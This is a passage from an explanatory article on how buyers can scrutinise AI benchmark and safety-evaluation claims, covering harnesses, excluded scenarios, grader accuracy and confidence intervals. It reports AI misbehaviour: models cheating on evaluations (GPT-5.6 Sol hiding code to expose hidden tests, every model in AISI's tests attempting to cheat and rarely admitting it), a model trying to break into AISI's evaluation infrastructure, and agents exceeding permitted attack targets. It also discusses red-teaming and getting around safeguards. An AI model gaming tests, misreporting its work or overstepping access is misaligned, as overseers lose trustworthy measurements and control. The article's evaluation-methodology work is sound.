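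Some tests use a second AI model to play a customer or a patient. The comparison should include that model too, since Epoch AI warns that the choice can have a sizable effect on the score. A cooperative simulated patient makes the test easier than a confused one does.

### Budgets and repeated attempts

The budget can change a score greatly or hardly at all, depending on the harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort, 62.7% at the maximum and, oddly, 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level. On the version of ASI-Bench with only a goal and data, moving GPT-5.6 Sol from its "xhigh" setting to "ultra" raised its score from 40.86 to 51.60. The cost of a run rose from about $684 to about $1,550.

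A small budget of tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) can also make a score too low. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA Diamond, but several hosting companies allowed fewer. In another case, the reasoning setting never reached the model on Amazon's service, so all three reasoning levels performed the same. When an outsider's score is lower than the vendor's, a buyer shouldn't assume the outsider's is right.

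The dispute over o3's score on FrontierMath was at least partly about how much computing the model used. OpenAI reported a score of over 25% from settings that used a lot of computing. Epoch AI, which runs its own evaluations with consistent, documented settings across models, later scored o3 well below that. Both figures could be correct. To find out how much of the gap came from computing, an outsider would need to know the token budget behind OpenAI's figure, as well as the exact problems and model version.

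A reader can sometimes calculate that a limit hardly affects the score. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level. Its scoring rule squares the ratio of human actions to the model's actions, so a model that finished right at the limit would earn (1/5)², or 4% of the credit for the level. A slower model would have earned less than that, so stopping it early removes less than 4% of the level's credit.

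ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs in its table cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. The policy may be out of date, and nothing suggests that the overspending favoured Astra, since the most expensive runs mostly had the lowest scores. Still, the discrepancy shows that even a test's owner can depart from the written method, and that publishing the costs lets outsiders notice.

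When a test is run several times, it matters whether the scores are averaged or the best one is picked. Zhou and colleagues ran nearly every combination three times and averaged the scores, which makes a result steadier without raising it. ARC Prize runs each configuration once, but it ran Astra at six effort levels, and the 99.9% is the best of the six adapter results. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's draft announcement had 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The choice hardly matters here, because the lowest of the six was 96.7%. On a noisier test, a vendor could gain several points by trying many settings and announcing the best result.

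A vendor that picks which score to report can also end up reporting one for a configuration that customers can't buy. After the Astra launch, OpenAI changed Sol's score on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5%. According to The Next Web, the higher score came from a reasoning level that Sol doesn't offer commercially, and OpenAI was looking into changing it back.

### When a departure makes it a different test

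The published method often specifies what evaluators may change. Zhou and colleagues invite people to pair the same model with different harnesses, so a vendor may use a new harness on ASI-Bench as long as it names the harness.

An evaluation's rules can change. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* ruled out special harnesses for the official leaderboard. In September, with the Astra results, ARC Prize decided to report Standard harness and Provider Adapter scores side by side, clearly labeled. A 99.9% score from the Provider Adapter would not have been allowed on the leaderboard in March. The buyer should therefore check the method's date as well as its name.

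If the test's rules don't cover a change, I would ask whether the change gives the system something it was meant to find for itself. Memory features are acceptable by this standard because they contain no information about any game, so Astra still had to discover the rules of games it had not seen. The replay program is not acceptable because it contains the solutions.

Many harnesses fall somewhere between these. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Its authors had evidently built in a strategy that suited some games, so a score like that partly reflects their work.

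The vendor ran GPT-5 on only 477 of the tasks, which makes the total score slightly uncertain. It was still the same test, because the model got no help with the tasks that remained.

### Unizen's 79.86 on ASI-Bench

On 4 November 2026, the Swedish company Unizen AI announced a score of 79.86 out of 100 on ASI-Bench. The best overall score in the benchmark's paper was 55.84, from GPT-5.6 Sol at its "ultra" setting. Unizen reported that its engine ran the whole benchmark on an ordinary laptop for an estimated $0.20 and beat all 18 combinations in the paper at every level of guidance.

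Unizen labelled the result "local, non-official", meaning that it ran the public scoring software itself and that the benchmark's organisers have not checked or ranked the result. Unizen says the benchmark's rules require this label. To its credit, the company also disclosed most of what a reader needs to judge the comparison.

Unizen's run used the public version of the tasks, whose reference answers are also public. There is a private version, but to get an official score on it, Unizen would have had to give the engine's outputs to the benchmark's operator, and it declined to protect its intellectual property. A private run could have shown whether the engine works on data Unizen had not seen. Unizen also points out that the paper doesn't identify which version its scores come from, so the two sets of scores may be based on different data.

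The four guidance levels measure how a system copes as its guidance is removed. The engine never reads the guidance, so its scores were nearly the same at all four levels (79.87, 79.87, 79.92 and 79.77), and Unizen acknowledges that this flat profile comes from the design. The four runs therefore amount to repeats of the same test.

The biggest difference is the system being tested. Unizen wrote separate code for each of the 60 tasks in advance, with help from other companies' AI models, and its engine uses no language model when it solves them. The agents in the paper had to read each task, choose a method, write the code and recover from their mistakes during the test, work that Unizen and its tools had done beforehand.

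Unizen's run is a different test, judged by the question I suggested above. Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether a general-purpose agent could work through a research project on its own. Unizen's result measures how well a company can write software for 60 known problems with public answers.

That can be a valuable skill. A bank that hires Unizen will also bring it a known problem and want code for it, so the result may be more relevant to the bank than a general agent's score, although the bank's problem won't come with the answers.

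The cost comparison has the same flaw. Unizen's $0.20 covers electricity and wear on the laptop while the finished code runs, but the roughly $1,550 for GPT-5.6 Sol includes finding the methods and writing the code. A fair comparison would add Unizen's development costs.

Unizen relies heavily on its records. The scoring software produces a receipt for each task, and each receipt has a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Unizen also links successive versions of its scoreboard with these hashes, so an old version can't change without breaking the link to the next. Unizen could in principle rebuild the entire chain, so the protection depends on someone outside the company holding a copy of the earlier hashes. Unizen says it publishes an index of the receipt hashes for this purpose.

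If that works as described, an auditor who receives a receipt can confirm that nobody has edited it since Unizen recorded it. The company also reports that separate re-runs reproduced the results. I see no particular reason to doubt that the code scores 79.86 on the public tasks.

The receipts can't show how Unizen developed the code, whether anyone consulted the reference answers, or how many earlier versions did worse. They also can't make the score comparable with those of general-purpose models. Someone could produce an equally perfect chain of receipts for the program that replays human moves on ARC-AGI-3, with each receipt accurately recording a score of 100%.

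Another kind of proof could let a customer check that a vendor tested the same model it sells. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that proves that a specific model generated a specific reply. FlashProve is still a prototype, and on each processor it needs about 72 times as much computing as ordinary use. The customer would still have to ask which tasks the vendor left out.

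### With and without safeguards

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should report safety tests both with and without safeguards such as refusal training and filters. Testing without safeguards estimates what the model could do for someone who got past them, while testing with them estimates how well they work.

Either result alone can mislead. A model that gives no dangerous help with its safeguards on may lack dangerous knowledge, or it may have a great deal of it behind a filter that an attacker will eventually get around. Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models that are no longer current. They first asked weapons-related chemistry questions that were harmless enough not to trigger the filters, then rewrote them as realistic dangerous requests.

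| Model | Correct answers to the chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

In the knowledge column, o1 looks similar to GPT-4o, and in the compliance column it looks similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro. A buyer needs both columns to see that o1 depended on its safeguards more than Gemini did. The knowledge column is only an approximation, because Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safeguards.

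A comparison between two models can be misleading if their safeguards differ. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", did so 48% of the time and Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI uses the phrase about safeguards only for Sol. The drop reflects a change in the model if Astra's safeguards were off too, but the safeguards may account for some of it if they were on. OpenAI could settle this by stating the configuration of each run.

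Whether to test with the safeguards on or off depends on the claim. A hospital needs the test with them on, as in the product it would buy. A regulator worried about stolen or jailbroken models needs the test with them off. A vendor may report both results, but it shouldn't present a capability score from the version without filters and a safety score from the version with them as if they described one product. The 97 and the zero in the invented launch post could come from two different versions in this way.

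### The 20 scenarios that the invented vendor dropped

Suppose the hospital obtains the vendor's records, and they show that the vendor ran each scenario it tested ten times instead of five and counted every run. The extra runs make the result for those scenarios steadier without inflating it. The larger problem is that the vendor never ran 20 of the scenarios, and repeating the others doesn't show how its system would perform on those 20.

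The vendor calls those 20 "not applicable", and it could be right. If a scenario requires the system to read an X-ray and the product accepts only text, there is nothing to test. But if the vendor dropped a scenario about a patient asking about an overdose because the product isn't meant for emergencies, the hospital should want it restored, since patients will ask anyway. The hospital needs to know why the vendor excluded each scenario, and whether it decided before or after seeing how the system behaved.

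Until then, it can only work out the limits, as with GPT-5. The raw result of 88% on 40 scenarios equals 35.2 full passes. Over all 60, the result could be anywhere from 58.7% (35.2/60), if the other 20 all failed, to 92% (55.2/60), if they all passed.

The claim of zero critical failures is consistent with a much wider range of results on the full test. If all 20 dropped scenarios would have produced a critical failure, the product would fail a third of the 60 prescribed scenarios, and the vendor's statement about its 400 trials would still be true. Such a bad result would be surprising, but the 400 trials contain no direct evidence about the dropped scenarios. Running those scenarios five times each, as the methodology prescribes, would take only 100 more trials.

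## How a trial is judged a failure

Even if the vendor ran the 20 missing scenarios, someone would still have to decide which of the new trials were failures, and the failure rate depends on that decision. The same 400 existing trials give a rate of 12% if the 48 that fell short of the full rubric count as failures, and the launch post's zero if only critical failures count.

### What counts as a failure

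What counts as a "critical" failure depends on the rubric. Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding, is safe. The product answers that ibuprofen is fine but suggests checking with a pharmacist. One grader could call this a critical failure because the advice is dangerous, while another could call it minor because a patient who followed the whole answer would talk to a pharmacist first.

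Red teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, have the same difficulty. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the grading model. Wan and colleagues point out that a grader could be checking whether the model did what the attacker asked, or whether the output could hurt anyone. In one of their tests, Meta's Llama 3 responded to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two automatic graders flagged the story for violence, while two others treated it as parody.

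If a grader scores trials on a scale, somebody has to choose the score at which a trial counts as a failure. Wan and colleagues tried two cutoffs on the same set of harm scores, which ran from 1 to 5. Attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time if a score of 3 or higher counted, and 1.3% of the time if only a 5 did. For another grader, which used a scale from 0 to 10, the success rate only varied from 5.6% to 6.2% with the cutoff, because the scores clustered at the two ends. A buyer can only tell how much the cutoff matters by seeing how the scores were distributed.

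A refusal is a pass on a test of whether a model helps criminals, and usually a failure on a test of medical knowledge. Vals AI's two GPQA Diamond scores for Claude Fable 5 differed by almost 38 points because of how Vals AI handled refusals. A hospital may need different rules for different scenarios, because declining to suggest a dose may be the safe answer to one patient, while declining to talk to a patient who has just taken an overdose could do serious harm.

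Some trials don't finish because the harness crashes or the network drops out. These trials provide little evidence about the system, so it is reasonable to repeat them or leave them out. But a trial that times out because the system got stuck in a loop is a real failure. The vendor should write down its rule for unfinished trials before it sees the results, as with excluded scenarios.

Graders also sometimes return no valid verdict. When this happens, *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a comparison of seven safety graders, excludes the grader's vote from both the numerator and the denominator. This does not bias the score if the missing verdicts are random. But if an AI grader tends to return no valid verdict on the most disturbing transcripts, the rule would remove the worst failures from the count.

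Together, these choices can change the score substantially. A hypothetical log of 100 trials might contain 78 clean passes, 4 plain failures, 7 partial failures, 5 refusals, 4 crashes and 2 passes that the system got by cheating.

| Counting rule | Failures | Trials counted | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only plain failures count, and crashes are left out | 4 | 96 | 4.2% |
| Partial failures count too | 11 | 96 | 11.5% |
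| Refusals count too | 16 | 96 | 16.7% |
| Cheating counts too | 18 | 96 | 18.8% |
| Crashes count too | 22 | 100 | 22.0% |

A vendor could announce 4.2% and a critic 22%, and both would have the log on their side.

### When the system cheats

Only two of the trials in that log involved cheating, so the rule for them made little difference. The rule mattered far more when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

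METR was trying to measure Sol's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that a model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same runs.

| How METR treated the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
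|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

The standard rule is reasonable because Sol didn't do those tasks as METR had set them. But the rule can understate a model's ability, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting the cheating as success gives Sol credit for work it never did. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. According to the technology site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are designed to take 16 hours or more.

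METR relied on other evidence, including further benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. A vendor with the same data could have announced any of the three estimates and still reported every run accurately.

Models other than Sol also try to cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model in the analysis tried to cheat some of the time. The rates in AISI's chart, as given in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, range from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos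 Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI saw no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated.

These are rates of attempted cheating, and AISI treats them as lower bounds because the AI monitor it used to search the run records may have missed some cases. AISI checked the monitor against cases that people had identified by hand. It also reviews transcripts manually before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results. Asking the models could not replace this work, because they didn't reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

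A single label for each run may not be enough. In one of AISI's runs, the task was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it. The model kept looking for a way around this and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The run is invalid as a measurement of hacking ability, but it is among the most useful runs AISI had for seeing how the model behaves when it is stuck. A vendor that deletes its invalid runs would lose this kind of evidence.

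Cheating doesn't always change a score by much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records corrections to the model's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. In March 2026, a month after the release, Anthropic ran an improved cheating detector over the results. The detector found three more unintended solutions in the best single-agent run, and Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent version, the detector found 11. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, and Opus 4.6 still got eight of them right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

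Both scores fell by 0.24 points, but Anthropic had used two different rules. If it had marked all 11 solutions wrong, the second score would have dropped by about 0.9 points. Rerunning the problems is the better method when possible, because it shows what the system can do without the shortcut. Anthropic also deserves credit for publishing corrections that lowered its own scores. But the original figures had been public for a month, and nobody outside the company could have found the three extra cases without the transcripts.

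### How accurate the grader is

Even with a clear definition of failure, a grader will apply it wrongly some of the time. The standard way to check an AI grader is to have people label a sample of the same transcripts without seeing its verdicts, and then compare. Two numbers summarise the result. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader catches. Specificity is the share of real passes that it correctly passes. (Some papers define both in terms of correct answers instead of failures, which swaps the two.)

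Wan and colleagues provide the counts needed to calculate these. They collected 1,040 responses from two older Llama models under attack. One of the researchers labelled them all by hand and found 48 successful attacks, each of which is a failure of the model's safeguards. Eight automatic graders then judged the same responses. The figures below use the paper's counts of misses and false alarms for four of those graders.

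| Grader | Failures caught, out of 48 | Sensitivity | False alarms, out of 992 | Specificity | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 85% | 27 | 97.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 94% | 20 | 98.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 56% | 6 | 99.4% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 27% | 45 | 95.5% | 5.6% |

The failure rate from the human labels was 4.6%. OpenAI Moderation's rate was fairly close, at 5.6%, but only because its false alarms offset the 35 of 48 failures it missed. Many of those false alarms were refusals. Moderation checks only the response, and it flagged answers in which the model mentioned a bomb while declining to help build one. So a vendor can't validate a grader just by showing that its overall rate is close to the human rate.

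A high rate of agreement with humans isn't enough either. Only 48 of the 1,040 responses in this sample were real failures, so a grader that never flagged anything would have agreed with the human labels 95% of the time. All eight graders gave the same verdict on 928 responses, but the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 failures. Researchers therefore often use kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The eight graders' kappas against the human labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.81.

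The choice of grader could reverse a comparison between models. The human labels showed little difference, with attacks succeeding 4.2% of the time against Llama 2 and 5.0% against Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer (1.9%, against 4.4% for Llama 2), and OpenAI Moderation made it look more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). The other six graders put the models within a percentage point of each other. The study had only one human labeller, and another person might dispute those judgements, so the sensitivities in the table are approximate.

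Other work suggests the problem is wider than these eight graders. The seven graders in *Do Encoders Suffice?* had a kappa of about 0.23 among themselves. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared AI graders with 6,442 human-verified samples from a range of attacks and found that the graders did only slightly better than a coin flip on average. The graders also tended to overstate how often attacks succeeded, which would make a vendor's product look worse than it is.

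### Correcting the count

If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are known, simple algebra can correct the reported failure rate. The grader's failures consist of the real failures it catches and the passes it wrongly flags:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

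If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.99 reports a failure rate of 5%, the true rate is (0.05 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.69, or about 5.8%. In 1,000 trials with 58 real failures, the grader would catch about 41 of them and wrongly flag about 9 of the 942 passes, for a total of 50, which matches the reported 5%.

This formula comes from medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to AI graders and worked out which way the error goes. An imperfect grader overstates a rate that is low enough and understates one that is high enough. For the grader in this example, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true failure rate of about 3.2%. Below that, false alarms outnumber the missed failures, and the product is better than its score. (The formula is no help with a reported zero,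 where it returns a negative number, and missed failures matter there for a different reason.)

When failures are rare, a small error in the grader's specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. If the specificity in the example were 0.97 instead of 0.99, the corrected rate would be 3.0% instead of 5.8%. In a sample of 100 human-labelled passes, those two specificities differ by about two false alarms, which could easily be luck. A corrected rate therefore needs a confidence interval that covers uncertainty about both the grader and the system. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a less accurate grader, getting an interval narrower than ten percentage points took about 200 human-labelled answers, even with an unlimited supply of AI-graded ones.

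The labeled answers also have to come from the system under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well the same AI grader judged two models. The measure was sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction formula and equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it judged answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 when it judged answers from Gemma 3. Dividing by 0.09 turns an error of one percentage point in the reported rate into an error of about 11 points. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, a correction based on one model's labels led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

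An AI grader may not be worth using at all. Lee and colleagues tested seven of them on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. After correction, none gave a more precise result than using the same number of human labels directly on the test. On an easier benchmark, one AI grader did. AI grading makes sense for tests with tens of thousands of trials, but the invented vendor has only 400. At five minutes each, people could read them all in about 33 hours.

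### When a vendor's model grades the vendor's product

The invented vendor used its own AI model as the grader, and AI models tend to score their own work too highly, a bias called self-preference. This bias is hard to measure because a good model's answers may deserve the high scores it gives them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for confusing deserved high scores with bias.

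In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) got around this by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas. They looked only at answers that had definitely failed a criterion. Some AI graders were over 50% more likely to pass such an answer if they had written it themselves. In the worst case, on coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed answers as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader on those tasks, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so high overall accuracy doesn't rule out self-preference.

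Pombal and colleagues also studied HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants that is much closer to what the hospital cares about. On it, GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of AI graders did. Correcting for a bias of that size would lower the invented vendor's score from 88% to 84%. Self-preference was stronger on criteria that describe something the assistant should *not* do, and on criteria about emergency referrals. A hospital's rubric for critical failures would probably include many criteria of both kinds.

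The effect isn't universal. On HealthBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear self-preference, and Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more harshly than other models'. Model rankings on *CAREBench* (2026), a test of risks to children, were much the same under different graders, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro graded alone. That consistency is more reassuring for a comparison of several products than for a vendor's claim about one product, since a grader can rank models correctly while giving them all too many points.

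*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every AI grader ranked its own answer higher than outside graders did, and that hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of graders from different companies reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. The invented vendor could have used such a panel, or at least a grader from another company. The hospital should also ask whether the vendor used the same grader to help train the product, because the product may then have learned to produce answers that this grader scores highly.

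### What to ask the vendor for

The hospital should start with the rubric, including the definition of a critical failure and the rules for partial failures, refusals, crashes and cheating. It also needs the date the vendor settled them. If its clinicians disagree with the definition, there is little point in checking how accurately the vendor applied it.

The next item is the grader's full prompt, with the model version and any cutoff, as Wan and colleagues recommend. The version matters for comparisons over time. In an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI warns that its graders, policies and datasets change, so readers should generally not compare its latest results directly with scores from earlier system cards.

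The vendor should also show how its grader compares with human labels on this product's transcripts. A figure such as "95% agreement" is not enough, for the reason given above. The hospital needs four counts: failures caught, failures missed, passes correctly identified and passes wrongly flagged. It should also ask who labelled the transcripts, because a software engineer may not notice a dangerous dose.

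Finally, the hospital should ask for transcripts and choose them itself. It could take all 48 trials that failed the rubric, plus a random sample of the 352 that passed. The 48 are the obvious place to start because the vendor's grader has already found something wrong with each. A clinician could read them in an afternoon, and a single critical failure among them would disprove the launch post's claim of zero critical failures.

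## How much evidence a number of trials carries

Suppose the hospital's clinicians read all 400 transcripts and agree with every grade, confirming that the product passed 352 of 400 trials, or 88%. A second test with new scenarios of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different figure, and the hospital needs to know how different it could be.

Much of the current advice on this goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, who works at Anthropic, noted that AI companies tend to put the highest score in bold without checking whether luck could explain it. The remedy is a confidence interval, a range of true pass rates that fit the result. The usual 95% interval for a pass rate p from n independent trials is:

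p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary from one test to the next. With p = 0.88 and n = 400, it is 1.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 85% to 91%. The "95%" means that if evaluators used this method on many tests, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

That result would be fairly precise if the trials were independent, as the formula assumes. But the vendor ran 40 scenarios ten times each, so its trials came in groups of ten.

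### Ten runs of one scenario

The vendor's result could have come out differently for two reasons. The product may answer the same patient well in one run and badly in the next. Scenarios also differ in difficulty, and another set of 40 might have included more hard ones.

Repeats reduce only the uncertainty about the pass rate on the scenarios tested. If the vendor ran each of the 40 scenarios a million times, it would know the pass rate on those 40 almost exactly, but it still wouldn't know how the model would do on a forty-first. Similarly, if you ask 40 patients for their opinion ten times each, you have still surveyed only 40 people, not 400.

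Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, credits to a 1965 textbook by Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. ρ is 0 if one run's result gives no clue about the next, and 1 if every run of a scenario ends the same way. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information.

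With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The vendor's 400 trials therefore carry about as much evidence as 73 independent ones, and the interval widens to 80.5% to 95.5%, or about 80% to 96% if the hospital rounds outward.

The published methodology would have provided more evidence from fewer trials. It prescribes 60 scenarios with five runs each, or 300 trials. At the same correlation, the design effect is 3, so those trials would have provided as much evidence as 100 independent ones.

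### Finding the correlation

To estimate ρ, the hospital needs trial-level data, the result of every run of every scenario. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) set out the calculation in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* Suppose the vendor's records show that 32 scenarios passed all ten runs and the other eight passed four each, for a total of 352 passes.

1. The variance within scenarios comes from multiplying each scenario's pass rate by its failure rate. The result is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the eight mixed scenarios and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.048. Multiplying by m/(m − 1), here 10/9, corrects for the small number of runs and gives 0.053.
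2. The variance between scenarios starts from the variance of the 40 pass rates, which is 0.059. Part of that is leftover luck from having only ten runs, so the hospital subtracts 0.053/10 and gets 0.054.
3. The correlation is the between-scenario share of the total: 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.053), or about 0.5.

A shortcut that avoids ρ is to treat each scenario's average as a single observation, as Miller advises. The standard deviation of the 40 pass rates is 0.243. Dividing it by √40 gives a standard error of 3.8 points and the same interval, 80.5% to 95.5%.

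Published advice sometimes gets this wrong. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) sensibly recommends reporting ρ alongside accuracy, but one of its formulas for the standard error divides by the total number of trials, as if repeats were independent. This contradicts the correct formula given later in the paper. A vendor could follow the paper in good faith and publish an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

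If the vendor withholds its trial-level data, measurements from other tests are a rough guide. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times per problem with each set of instructions. In the 14 models they could compare cleanly, they found correlations from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. All five runs ended the same way on about 80% of problems, so the later runs added little. Those runs used a low temperature, which makes answers more repeatable. Agents vary more. On GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks with tools, Mustahsan and colleagues found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77.

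| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval for the vendor's 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 84.8% to 91.2% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 108 | 81.9% to 94.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 73 | 80.5% to 95.5% |
| 0.75 | 7.75 | 52 | 79.1% to 96.9% |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 77.9% to 98.1% |

The cautious choice is the bottom row, which means counting scenarios and ignoring the repeats. If a vendor thinks this is unfair, it can publish its 40 pass rates.

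### Scenarios that resemble one another

Even a count of 40 may be too high. If ten of the scenarios are versions of the same question about warfarin, a product that handles warfarin poorly will probably fail most of them. The hospital should then count those ten scenarios as one.

GSM-Symbolic generates school maths problems by changing the details in a set of templates. Qiu used it to measure how much it can matter when problems share a template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next. When the 100 problems came from ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, but the ordinary interval stayed about as wide, so it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

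Allowing for related questions increases the standard error more on some tests than on others. Miller found that it made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

Earlier results on the same test can help a buyer who lacks the new system's data. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, and Qiu used published results from a few earlier systems to predict how much a score would vary if all the tasks came from only two. With three earlier systems, the prediction was nearly right for a typical system, although individual systems differed a good deal.

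### The pass rate on which scenarios?

Whether to count scenarios or trials also depends on whether the hospital wants to know accuracy on these exact scenarios (benchmark accuracy) or on others like them (generalized accuracy). NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026) asks evaluators to say which of the two they are estimating, but doesn't prescribe one formula.

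If the hospital cared only about these 40 scenarios, the uncertainty would come from variation between runs and not from the scenarios' difficulty. The standard error would be √(0.053/400), or 1.2 points, and the interval would be about 86% to 90%. The ordinary interval of 85% to 91% is therefore too wide for the 40 scenarios and much too narrow for new ones. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in their coding data, where the ordinary interval was wrong by a factor of about two in each direction.

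A hospital will see situations outside the 40 scenarios, so it should use the wide interval. Even the wide interval is valid only if the 40 are like a random sample of the situations that matter. The vendor chose them by dropping 20 others, and no formula based on the remaining 40 can correct for that.

NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of AI 800-3, recommends a more elaborate tool called a generalized linear mixed model. This method estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system together, and it can give narrower intervals if its extra assumptions hold. It can also reveal differences that don't show up in an average. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of puzzles about simple tables and a set about logical arguments. On the table puzzles, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their results varied more from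 question to question. Repeating questions would therefore add less information on the table puzzles than on the logical ones.

### When the usual formula breaks down

The formula with 1.96 in it uses the normal approximation, which treats possible results as following a bell curve. The approximation works well for middling scores on thousands of independent questions, but badly for the high scores on small tests that vendors often announce.

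Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the alternatives on simulated evaluations with known true pass rates. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve.) Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. It did worse on smaller tests. It can also extend above 100%, and it shrinks to nothing when a system passes everything, as if 20 passes out of 20 proved perfection. (A count of zero failures needs its own treatment, which comes in the next section.)

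The Wilson interval avoids these problems with a slightly longer formula, where z = 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

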